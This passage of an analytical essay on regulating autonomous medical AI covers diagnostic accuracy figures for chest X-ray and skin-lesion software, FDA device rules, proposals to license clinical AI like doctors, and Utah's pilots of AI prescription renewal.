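| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

The software refers 594 of the 600 abnormal films to radiologists, a sensitivity of 99%. It clears only 112 of the 400 normal films, a specificity of 28%, so radiologists still have 882 films to read. The hospital will mostly want to know how reliable a clearance is. Of the 118 films that the software cleared, 6 were abnormal, or about 5%. A manager who took "99% sensitivity" to mean that 1% of clearances are wrong would underestimate the error rate by a factor of five.

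As with the tuberculosis test, the share of wrong results depends on how common disease is. At a clinic where only 100 films in 1,000 were abnormal, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would clear 252 normal films and 1 abnormal one. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the films it cleared would be abnormal, and the radiologists would have a quarter fewer films to read.

Real results have been close to the first example. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish study in which Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on existing films of 1,529 adults from four hospitals. The software passed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films to radiologists and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. Ten of its 130 clearances were therefore wrong, although only one of those ten films showed a finding that radiologists classed as critical.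 Across the studies in the review, when researchers set the threshold for autonomous use, sensitivity was above 99% and specificity ranged from 28% to 67%.

Part of that range may reflect disagreement about what "normal" means. An old scar on the lung is abnormal, but reporting it may help nobody. A film taken after an operation can look strange but show what the surgeon expects. Nash and colleagues want the profession or its regulators to agree on a definition before any hospital uses such software, and they want manufacturers to publish the one they used. Otherwise, two products could both label films "normal" but mean different things by it.

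ChestLink was the first product to receive a European certificate (a CE mark, class IIb) for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Nash and colleagues explain that using it this way would be illegal in Britain, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report. About 330,000 X-rays in the country have nevertheless been waiting more than 30 days for a report. The rules cover only ionising radiation, so they don't apply to photographs of the skin. An English hospital may therefore let software send home a patient with a suspicious mole but may not let it report a chest X-ray as normal, a difference that would be hard to defend on grounds of risk.

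Abstaining is safe only if the cases that the system passes on are handled well. In the IDx-DR trial, 33 patients got no result because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the other patients. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA therefore tells clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. Systems can also abstain when an image is clear but hard to interpret. Xi (2026) reports in *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* on a model that checks scans for retinal swelling and flags uncertain ones for a specialist. Its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90% in a working screening programme.

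### Sending patients home with harmless skin lesions

DERM has the widest of these three mandates, because a patient it clears may leave the cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at their skin. In England, GPs refer patients with suspected skin cancer urgently, and hospitals should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. Only about 6% of these patients have skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices. NICE counted 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 vacancies, using 2021 figures.

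A staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM assigns it to one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign, and chooses the more serious one if the lesion has features of two. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. A dermatologist reviews the images of any lesion DERM classes as cancer or pre-cancer. NHS England expects the software to discharge around 30% of cases, according to its *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

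People connected with the manufacturer carried out the largest published evaluation. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed 14,500 cases at two hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Among 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, they found a sensitivity for melanoma of 95% to 100%. In a commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that the company had changed the algorithm partway through. The reply, *Response*, conceded that the results might have some attrition bias, which arises when cases drop out of a study before their outcomes are known. It argued that this did not undermine the findings, and that in a later check on about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS sites the system still met the company's targets of at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for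 basal cell carcinoma.

More recent figures come from dermatologists in the north-west of England with no stated link to the company. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) examined the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed in their department, from November 2024. They reported a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21% for DERM, against 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. Both of DERM's figures come from 353 biopsied lesions, most of which DERM had already sent on to the clinic as suspicious. Very few of the plainly harmless lesions that it cleared are included, so the figures probably understate its specificity and overstate its sensitivity, and they don't show how it would perform alone.

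In this department, a human reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged. Four lesions that DERM had called benign turned out to be cancer: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do. Working alone, DERM would have discharged all four patients. The reviewers also agreed to discharge 231 lesions, and without biopsies nobody can say how many cancers the software and the humans both missed. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing the human check "may be premature". They also acknowledged the benefit, which was that about a fifth of the lesions never needed an in-person appointment.

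DERM's mandate excludes many kinds of patients and lesions. In that department it could not assess anyone under 18, anyone with four or more lesions, or any lesion that was ulcerated, wider than 2.3 centimetres, previously biopsied, hidden by hair or a tattoo, or on the genitals, palms or soles. People with dark skin are eligible, but there is little evidence on them. Only 4 of the 1,230 lesions belonged to patients recorded as African and 16 to patients recorded as Asian. NICE therefore limited DERM's authority by requiring a health professional's review for people with black or brown skin until there are more data.

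It is less clear how binding these limits are. NICE allowed DERM's use for three years from May 2025, on condition that the company collects evidence, and may withdraw the recommendation if it doesn't. NHS England advises hospitals to begin with a second reading by a clinician and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence", but does not say what level of agreement would justify that confidence. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes NICE's safeguards as guidance that hospitals can consider locally, although the company offers to route patients with the darkest skin to a clinician.

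Use of DERM is growing faster than the evidence for it. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and kept its recommendations, three months before Earnshaw and colleagues published. In October, DERM went live across 18 NHS trusts in south-east England (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). The rollout newly covers 9 million people, according to the company's announcement, *NHS England South East Rolls Out Skin Analytics' AI Skin Cancer Checks* (2026). If DERM misses few dangerous cancers, a great many people will wait less. But the argument for narrow mandates depends on a trial that compares DERM's discharges with biopsies or long follow-up, and the published evidence does not yet include one.

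### Keeping the limits after release

A trial tests one version of a system, on certain patients and with certain equipment. Any of these can change once the system is on sale. American regulators try to keep them the same in several ways.

The FDA authorises a device for a stated intended use. IDx-DR is authorised for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and for use with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. Under the accompanying warnings, the software must not be used with scanned pictures or to screen for diabetes. The intended use limits what the company may claim, but American doctors can generally use an authorised device for other purposes if they think it appropriate. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts this off-label use among the main failings of the device rules.

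The version has to stay fixed as well. A system that kept learning from its patients would soon differ from the one in the trial, and nobody would know whether it was better or worse. But a ban on all changes would leave known errors in place. The federal rule for retinal software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires manufacturers to specify in advance what size of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, the company must make a new submission to the FDA before releasing a change of that size.

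Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. A company might, for example, plan to retrain its software for a second camera and release the update only if sensitivity on 500 new patients stays above 87%. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without another submission. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) describes these plans as final and in use, while the FDA's broader guidance on AI devices over their whole life was still a draft in August 2026.

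New equipment can greatly affect how well a system performs. IDx-DR's manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, wanted a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023. Skin Analytics has made a similar change. In June 2026 it announced the certification of DERM Zero, which works with a standard smartphone (Skin Analytics, 2026). Results that hospitals obtained with the magnifying lens don't show how well DERM Zero performs.

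A system's accuracy can fall even when nobody changes the software, for example when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, older people move into the area, or doctors redefine a disease. Engineers call this drift. Radiologists normally catch each other's errors when they compare reports, but Nash and colleagues point out that this check disappears when no radiologist reads the film. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the films the software has cleared.

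Sampling works poorly when errors are rare. Suppose that 1 clearance in 250 is wrong, and a hospital rereads 100 cleared films. The chance of finding no errors is about 67%. If drift then doubles the error rate to 1 in 125, the chance is still about 45%, so a clean audit would hardly show whether the rate had changed. The hospital would need to reread thousands of films, or combine its results with those of other hospitals, as Skin Analytics does in its quarterly reports. Those reports can also miss errors, because they rely on lesions with a final diagnosis, and a patient whom DERM wrongly sends home may get a final diagnosis only if she comes back.

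Kim reports that 96% of the AI devices on the American market came through a route that requires a product to be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, a test he thinks makes no sense for machine learning. Seven of the eight authorisations for retinal software came through the same route. But the rule for this class also requires clinical data on sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, so a company can't rely on equivalence alone. Kim's criticism is stronger where no such rule exists. He is also right to worry about oversight after release. Chambers reports that the FDA's leaders intend to rely more on monitoring and less on review before sale, and Kim considers the agency's record on monitoring poor. A narrow mandate protects patients much less than its terms suggest if nobody enforces it after the first year.

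### Diseases the system was not asked about

An ophthalmologist who examines a diabetic patient's retina may notice signs of another disease, but IDx-DR does not report them. In its trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared 6 of them. It also cleared 13 of 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. These results were correct for the software's specified task, but a patient it cleared could still lose her sight to a disease it does not check for.

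Abràmoff and colleagues reply that few patients are affected. About a third of people with such an enlarged hollow have some form of glaucoma, so perhaps 2 of the 819 patients went home with glaucoma. They add that research has shown a benefit from detecting retinopathy early, but not yet from detecting glaucoma or macular degeneration early. The FDA also warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and advises people with diabetes to see an eye specialist for that.

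Whether this is enough depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. For the majority who skip their eye examinations, a test for one disease is better than no test. But a patient who would have seen an ophthalmologist may now think her eyes have been checked, and replacing a wide examination with a narrow one could harm her. The accuracy trial doesn't show which kind of patient a clinic has more of, so the clinic would have to find out how many patients stop seeing the specialist after a clear result.

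The other main objection is that a narrow system can't help someone who doesn't know what is wrong, like the coughing man who goes home with a correct result of "normal". In Nash and colleagues' version, he is a lifelong smoker who is losing weight, and he may still need a CT scan. A radiologist who reads the request form might recommend one. Software that receives only the image will report "normal", and a hurried GP may then investigate no further. A hospital could reduce the danger by preventing the software from deciding alone whenever the request form mentions weight loss.

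Supporters of narrow mandates can fairly say that the software was never responsible for this patient. His GP is still in charge of finding out what is wrong, and if software takes over some routine work, she and her colleagues may have more time for him. That benefit is plausible but unproven. NICE found it unclear whether DERM would free dermatologists to see people with other skin conditions. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists left with only the difficult films may tire sooner and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never develop that sense.

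Combining many narrow systems, each with its own trial, to cover unexplained complaints would produce many false alarms. If a healthy person took 20 tests, each with a specificity of 95%, and the errors were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. Nearly two healthy people in three would get at least one false alarm. Doctors avoid this by choosing a few tests that suit the patient and interpreting each result in light of the others. Trials of the 20 separate systems would not show whether a machine could make that choice.

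## The view that machines should be licensed like clinicians

A general-purpose model can at least try to choose which test a patient should have first, a choice that twenty separate tests cannot make. If a man reports a three-week cough, a chatbot may ask whether he smokes, whether he has lost weight and which pills he takes, and then suggest one test. Supporters of a third view want regulators to treat such a system as they treat a new doctor or nurse. Examiners would test it, and clinicians would supervise its first cases. A board would then license it for certain kinds of work and could revoke the licence.

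A licence is the usual way of giving a person discretion in medicine. Examiners test a new doctor on a sample of the thousands of problems her patients may have, senior doctors watch her work for several years, and the state then lets her settle questions that nobody specified in advance. If the same procedure worked for software, it could support a much wider mandate than IDx-DR's and still set limits on it.

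### One model, thousands of uses

A general model's intended use, unlike IDx-DR's, does not fit into one sentence. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, describes a model that reads CT scans, sets drug doses and counsels patients, and whose maker cannot list every use beforehand. Even if the maker could, testing each use separately would be impractical. If a model handled 3,000 distinct questions and each needed a trial with 800 patients, about as many as IDx-DR's, the trials would need 2.4 million patients.

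Device rules are also designed for a product that has one manufacturer and stays much the same after review. But developers of general models update them often, and a hospital's chatbot may run on one company's model, which a second company has adapted for medicine and a third has extended with a plug-in. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the regulator may struggle to determine whose device it was. Sarangi and Datta (2026), in *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, describe the same mismatch in radiology, where newer systems plan a task, use specialist models and start further steps themselves.

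None of this proves that a regulator must license the whole model. The FDA could authorise one model for twenty separate uses and no others, but people would still use it for other things. Dattani reports that general models probably already meet the legal definition of a medical device, yet remain largely unregulated. Without a licence for the whole model, those other uses may therefore go unsupervised in practice.

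### Exams, a residency and a disciplinary board

The best-known proposal comes from Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, which they wrote with Ateev Mehrotra. They compare today's worries about AI with the late nineteenth century, when quack remedies were common and doctors' training varied widely, and licensing helped to restore order. Their closest model is the nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who treats patients under a doctor's supervision. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, sets out the parallels, which amount to seven steps:

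1. The developer applies for a licence for its base model and defines the competences it should have.
2. The model takes technical tests for each competence, the equivalent of national board examinations.
3. It works under supervision in an accredited health system, in what the proposal calls a residency.
4. The licence sets its scope of practice, meaning which functions it may perform, for which patients, how independently and with what supervision.
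5. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own premises, and can switch the model off if its results fall below a set level.
6. Every year the model takes updated versions of its tests, and the board reviews data on its clinical performance.
7. A board handles complaints. It can put the model on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes what it did.

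For the man with the cough, such a licence might let the model take his history and read his X-ray on its own but require a doctor's approval before treatment for tuberculosis. HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, so a hospital with many HIV patients might not let the model read X-rays until the hospital had checked it on its own patients. Hospitals already do something similar with surgeons, whose licences cover far more operations than any one hospital lets them perform.

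Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal board to run all this. Failing that, they would have the FDA assess models before release, so that developers would not need fifty state licences. Selected health systems would supervise the residencies, and state medical boards would handle discipline.

Bressman and colleagues are cautious about how far the licence should reach. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs without sign-off, but they think independent practice "may still be a stretch". Their licence could loosen supervision one function at a time, shifting more of the liability to the developer at each step.

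### Systems with no clinician on each case

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel extended the idea to fully autonomous systems in an article that *JAMA* published online in April 2026. Their reason is the shortage of doctors, according to the extract in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman told Penn LDI that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians, and that letting AI take over a defined part of care is "the only path that actually expands capacity".

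That claim is too strong, because if software saved a doctor a third of the time she spends on each patient, she could see 50% more patients. But the argument holds for a clinic with no doctor, and Bergman's main example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians.

To work in a clinic, the model would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. The licence would cover a defined scope in that setting and last one or two years. It might allow the model to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Some patients with routine problems could finish their visit without seeing a clinician, and the model would escalate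 serious cases and any outside its scope.

The biggest addition is a new federal body, the Office of Clinical AI Oversight, inside the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress would give it power to certify autonomous systems, and developers' fees would fund the office. It would set its tests with the organisations that accredit hospitals and doctors' training. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would keep control over matters such as scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

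Bergman also objects to reviewing a model without looking at where it is used. A 2026 White House order suggests voluntary federal review of some powerful models before release, but he argues that the risk to patients arises in the clinic. His example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor had reported good results, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis patients in their hospital. If only the base model were licensed, it could likewise pass review and then perform poorly in a hospital, which is why the hospital's own check matters so much in both proposals.

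### The Cicero and ALEC bills

The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has turned the idea of a licence into a model bill, which state legislators can copy and introduce. The first version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, dates from January 2026, and the second, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, from August. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), has closely matching wording. ALEC brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, and it posts drafts from members before they vote on them. A draft bill from the Iowa Legislature uses terms from Cicero's January version.

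Under all of these texts, the company that runs the service holds the licence. Each licence has a class and an autonomy level. Class A covers clinical services that do not depend on FDA clearance, Class B covers FDA-cleared software, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. The autonomy level depends on what the software does and how serious the patient's condition is.

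| Condition | Gives information | Advises | Acts under supervision | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence | L2 if it orders tests, drugs or devices, otherwise no licence | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | No licence | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | L1, unless it only informs someone else's judgement | L2 | L3 |

A fourth level, L0, is for exempt services that want a licence anyway, for example so that they can bill for their work.

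Placing the man with the cough in this table requires judging how serious his condition is, which is part of the diagnosis. The bills classify a condition by how the patient presents and what information is available at the time, so a tumour that looks like a lingering cold counts as non-critical. Software that suggests possible diagnoses directly to patients, but only for apparently minor complaints, would need no licence, even though some of those complaints will turn out to be serious.

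Cicero changed several terms between January and August.

| Term | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes and autonomy levels | A to C, L0 to L3 | Unchanged |
| Decision deadline | 30 days to check that the application is complete, then 90 days to decide | Unchanged |
| Board | Eleven members, independent, grants licences and makes rules | Nine members, advises a state official who does both |
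| New rules that restrict scope or market entry | Two-thirds vote, with evidence of a risk to patients | Unchanged |
| Provisional licence | Up to two years | At least two years, unless the official approves an early upgrade |
| Records of each software version | All weights, logic and prompts | Exempts outside components that the company can't access, such as general language models |

If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once one of its officials swears that it meets the minimum requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. Cicero wants this rule to stop officials from blocking applications by ignoring them. But the state is most likely to run late when an application is hard to judge or several arrive together, and in those weeks patients would depend on the company's word.

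The August board is advisory, except that two-thirds of its members, six of nine, must still approve any general rule that restricts what licensed services may do. Any four members can therefore block such a rule. Four seats go to people with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety, and four to licensed health workers, so either group could veto a new restriction by itself. The official doesn't need the board's approval to loosen the rules or to limit or suspend an individual company.

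Cicero defends the vote as protection against health professions that use safety rules to keep out competitors. The AMA's record on nurses suggests this danger is real. But a neutral remedy would require the same evidence and majority for widening a licence as for narrowing one. The bills instead authorise a service by default unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data. For a new kind of system, those data may not exist until patients have used it for some time.

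Other terms are stricter. To qualify for a licence under the August version, companies must meet published benchmarks set at the level of a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. During the provisional period, the official can limit a service to certain counties, cap its number of patients or require physicians to confirm its first decisions. But the limits on location and patient numbers don't apply to a consenting patient whose physician attests to a special need, and living in an area short of health professionals counts as one. The services would probably find most of their patients in those areas.

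The bills conflict with Bergman's plan over who should judge competence. He wants the federal government to certify the systems and advises states not to do so themselves. The Cicero Institute treats AI care as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, its pitch to companies, promises deployment "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". A state cannot deliver that alone. The August bill disclaims any power to authorise what federal law prohibits, so if the FDA considers a Class A service a device, the state licence will not protect it. Cicero's best precedent is a 2025 ruling on tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. A federal court in Texas held that the FDA could not regulate those tests as devices, but a laboratory test is very different from a program that prescribes.

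### Gradual routes without a licence

Some regulators are opening staged routes for medical AI without creating a new kind of practitioner. In October 2026, Abu Dhabi's Department of Health published an AI Clinician Framework, which covers research, authorisation and oversight for AI that performs clinical work and keeps physicians accountable (Emirates 24|7, *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research*, 2026). It also requires referral pathways to human doctors (Yesil, *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment*, 2026). Despite its name, the framework is closer to the AMA's position than to Cicero's. Israel has a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under supervision, and the FDA has a 2026 pilot for generative AI devices.

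The AMA has moved slightly towards the licensing view since its June meeting. By October it had a governance framework for AI agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*. Setting a condition for that authority suggests that the AMA does not want to reserve every diagnosis for physicians permanently.

Other proposals would keep AI under device law but change how the law works. *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025), by a team centred on Dresden's technical university, proposes voluntary pathways that developers of agents could choose instead of ordinary approval. As a quicker measure, TU Dresden (2025) describes wider use of enforcement discretion, in which a regulator accepts that a product is a medical device but chooses not to enforce some of the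 rules. The regulator would then have open discretion in Hart's sense, and patients would depend on how carefully it used that discretion.

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* argued in 2023 that governments should create voluntary pathways for products that practise independently instead of licensing them. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, from March 2026, proposes a similar voluntary route at the FDA for purely autonomous software. Developers would work with hospitals and clinicians to monitor their products throughout their use, and the existing routes would stay open for everything else.

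These proposals have a practical advantage over a licence, because the FDA already has staff, legal powers and long experience with medical software. Their weakness is that they are voluntary, so a developer will tend to pick whichever route costs less. A new route therefore protects patients only if it requires equally strong evidence in a different form, such as results from the first 10,000 patients instead of a trial before release. It also leaves the original problem unsolved if the developer must still name one intended use.

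### How far a model resembles a new doctor

An examination for doctors works even though it leaves out most of the abilities they need, because people who pass nearly always have them. A candidate who can choose the right drug for heart failure can almost certainly also notice that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, and remember what he said five minutes ago. A model may have learned to answer the questions without acquiring these other abilities. It might identify heart failure in a paragraph written by an examiner but miss it when a patient mentions his swollen ankles in passing.

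Bergman's pass mark, the median candidate's score, is low for a model, even though half of human candidates score below it and most of them still become doctors. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 correctly answered 86.5% of questions in the style of the licensing exam, when about 60% was enough to pass. Raising the pass mark would not help much, because the doubt is about what the exam doesn't test.

Supporters can reply that this is what the residency is for. Supervised work would expose a model to confused, frightened and rambling patients. It would be a far better test than the exam, but it could easily be too short. Suppose a model has a serious blind spot that affects 1 patient in 500. If clinicians review 500 of its cases, there is a 37% chance that no such patient will appear. They would need to review about 1,500 cases to reduce that chance to 5%, and they would still have to notice the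 mistake.

A new doctor may have a blind spot like that, but hers affects only her own patients. If she sees 2,000 people a year, about 4 of them are at risk. A model that sees 2 million people a year would put 4,000 at risk. If a thousand doctors saw those 2 million people instead, and 50 of the doctors had the same blind spot, about 200 people would be at risk. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye compare a model's errors to a doctor's gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside Bressman and colleagues' article. A single error may look much like a doctor's, but a model can repeat it with far more patients.

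Using one model in many clinics can also make its mistakes easier to find and correct. Four mistakes in one doctor's practice may never reveal a pattern, but thousands of similar ones in a shared database might. The developer can then correct every copy of the model at once, whereas a medical board would have to find and retrain each doctor who makes the same mistake. This only works if someone collects the results from all the clinics. A model's licence therefore needs stronger reporting duties than a doctor's, and a residency whose length depends on how many patients the model will later be used on.

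Updates weaken the comparison further. A doctor who takes a course gains some knowledge and otherwise stays the same, but an update can improve a model's advice on asthma and damage its advice on drug doses, and the developer may not know until someone checks. Bressman and colleagues would retest models each year, but a developer that updates its model every month would release eleven versions between tests. Device law handles updates better, since IDx must go back to the FDA before it releases a substantial change. A licence could similarly require a new test after any substantial change.

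Under Cicero's August exemption, by contrast, a company that builds its service on another firm's language model would not have to keep a copy of that model, even though it is the component most likely to change a patient's diagnosis. If a patient were harmed and the other firm had since replaced the model, investigators might be unable to rerun the version that advised him.

Rittenberg and colleagues are not hostile to licensing. They call the proposal "a clever thought experiment", agree that it could be more flexible than device law and accept that present rules suit many single-purpose tools. But they raise three difficulties:

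- Someone must assess a model's specific dangers before patients use it, so some central regulation will probably remain necessary.
- It is unclear who would take responsibility for the model's decisions and for the harm that its errors cause.
- Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but it is uncertain whether anyone could build a similar system with enough expertise in AI.

Supporters have a good answer to the first difficulty. Bressman and colleagues keep a role for the FDA before release, and Bergman's federal office would be a central regulator. On responsibility, both the Bressman proposal and the Cicero bills name people or companies who would answer for errors, though patients may not like every term. The third difficulty is the most serious. Bergman would draw on the bodies that accredit training and hospitals, whose expertise is in doctors and institutions. Funding the office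 through developers' fees could pay for engineers, but a regulator that depends on those fees may find it harder to refuse a licence.

A more precise licence would also help. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy, from A0, where software only provides information, to A4, where it manages care and adapts as it goes. They assign a level to each combination of task and action in a particular workflow, so one model could be at A1 when it suggests a cause for a cough, because a clinician decides what to do, and at A3 when it orders a sputum test within set bounds. Each permission would list its operating conditions and supporting evidence, and the clinic would suspend or downgrade it if those conditions were no longer met. They stress that their examples do not show that delegated action is safe, and that a clinic may have good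 reason to stay at the lower levels.

Requiring separate evidence for every task and action removes some of the appeal of a licence, because the developer must again test uses one by one, although it could share evidence between similar tasks. Under a licence for general practice, the public has to accept that competence on the tested tasks will carry over to the others. Long experience with doctors supports that assumption, but regulators don't yet have comparable experience with models, and an update may make some of what they learn obsolete.

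Discipline also works differently for a model. Fear of losing her licence makes a doctor more careful but would not affect a model, so the company has to face the threat instead, as it does under Cicero's bill. Suspending one doctor leaves her colleagues at work, but suspending one model could remove the only source of care in a hundred rural clinics at once. Cicero's bill requires each company to plan for losing its licence, with patients' records transferred within 72 hours, but it does not specify who would see the patients. Unless a board knows who would, it will be reluctant to suspend the model even when it should.

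## Staged authority in practice: Utah's pilots

Utah lets software make some medical decisions without licensing it. The state signs temporary agreements with individual companies and can end them at any time. Each company must also have clinicians ready to take over, so the state can return every decision to human review without closing the service.

Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have agreements under which software renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system diagnoses acne and prescribes the first treatment. The company Expect Fitness plans to use software to assess women with pelvic floor problems and design their exercises.

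### A state rule relaxed for one company

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) provides for regulatory mitigation agreements, which let a company use an AI product despite a state rule that would otherwise restrict it.

1. The company applies to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It must show that it has the expertise, the money and a plan for monitoring risks.
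2. The office negotiates terms with the company and with the agency that enforces the rule, and all of them sign. For medical pilots the agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.
3. The agreement lists the limits on use, the safeguards, the relief from the rule, the disclosures to consumers and the reports the company must file.
4. The company operates for up to 12 months while the office audits it. The office can grant two extensions of 12 months each.
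5. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the old rule applies again.

Doctronic's main obstacle was the rule against practising without a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the "Draft" in its title, commits the Division to taking no action over software that authorises prescription renewals, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The commitment doesn't cover the company's other services, including a free chatbot that discusses any condition a person describes and that, by Doctronic's count, had already handled more than 14 million chats.

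Like Cicero's proposed licences, these agreements can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe the drugs. Utah correctly responds that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority, but this doesn't answer either question.

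### Renewing a prescription and starting one

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that no pilot gives a tool "an open-ended license to diagnose". The renewal pilots involve almost no diagnosis. In Doctronic's, patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this information with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The software then asks whether the drug is working, what else they take, and whether they have new symptoms or have missed any blood tests. If their answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal; otherwise, it passes them to a physician.

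Doctronic's software asks patients about new symptoms, which partly addresses the worry that it would renew a blood pressure pill that was causing a cough. Lisinopril, which can cause one, is on the company's list of about 190 drugs. If a patient taking it mentions a cough, the software should send him to a doctor, but if he doesn't connect the cough to the pill and answers that he feels fine, it will probably renew the pill. Either way, the software could not switch him to another drug, because only a physician may start a drug or change a dose.

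Nolla's system may start patients on a drug, but only for acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, give some medical history and upload photographs of their faces in different lighting. The system maps the skin and picks a treatment from a state-approved list. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician.

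| Limit | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Should this prescription continue unchanged? | The same, for psychiatric drugs | Is this mild or moderate acne, and which treatment suits it? |
| The patients | Utah residents with a verified identity and prescription | Patients on maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants | Adults in Utah who are not pregnant or breastfeeding |
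| The permitted actions | Renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalate | Renew or escalate, but never for benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Prescribe topical drugs such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, or escalate |
| The human review | Sign-off, then retrospective review of every case, then of a sample | The same | The same, but accounts of the numbers differ |
| The duration | 12 months from signing | 12 months | 12 months from launch |

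None of the three pilots may handle controlled substances, and the state can end any of the agreements early. Nolla's trial period is better designed than Doctronic's. Doctronic's trial year began in October 2025, but the state did not announce the pilot until January 2026, so the company lost part of the year before the public had heard of the pilot.

The hard stops depend on different kinds of evidence. Legion's software must escalate a patient if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Much of that depends on what patients disclose. Nolla's system must stop for anyone under 18, which is easy to check, and for anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a severity scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. If the system grades the photographs itself,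 it could underrate a severe case and therefore miss the hard stop. A physician would catch this error only by looking at the photographs as well as the proposed prescription.

### How review loosens

Doctronic's agreement has three phases. A Utah-licensed physician reviews the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement names several benchmarks, including concordance with physicians, but sets no figure for any of them.

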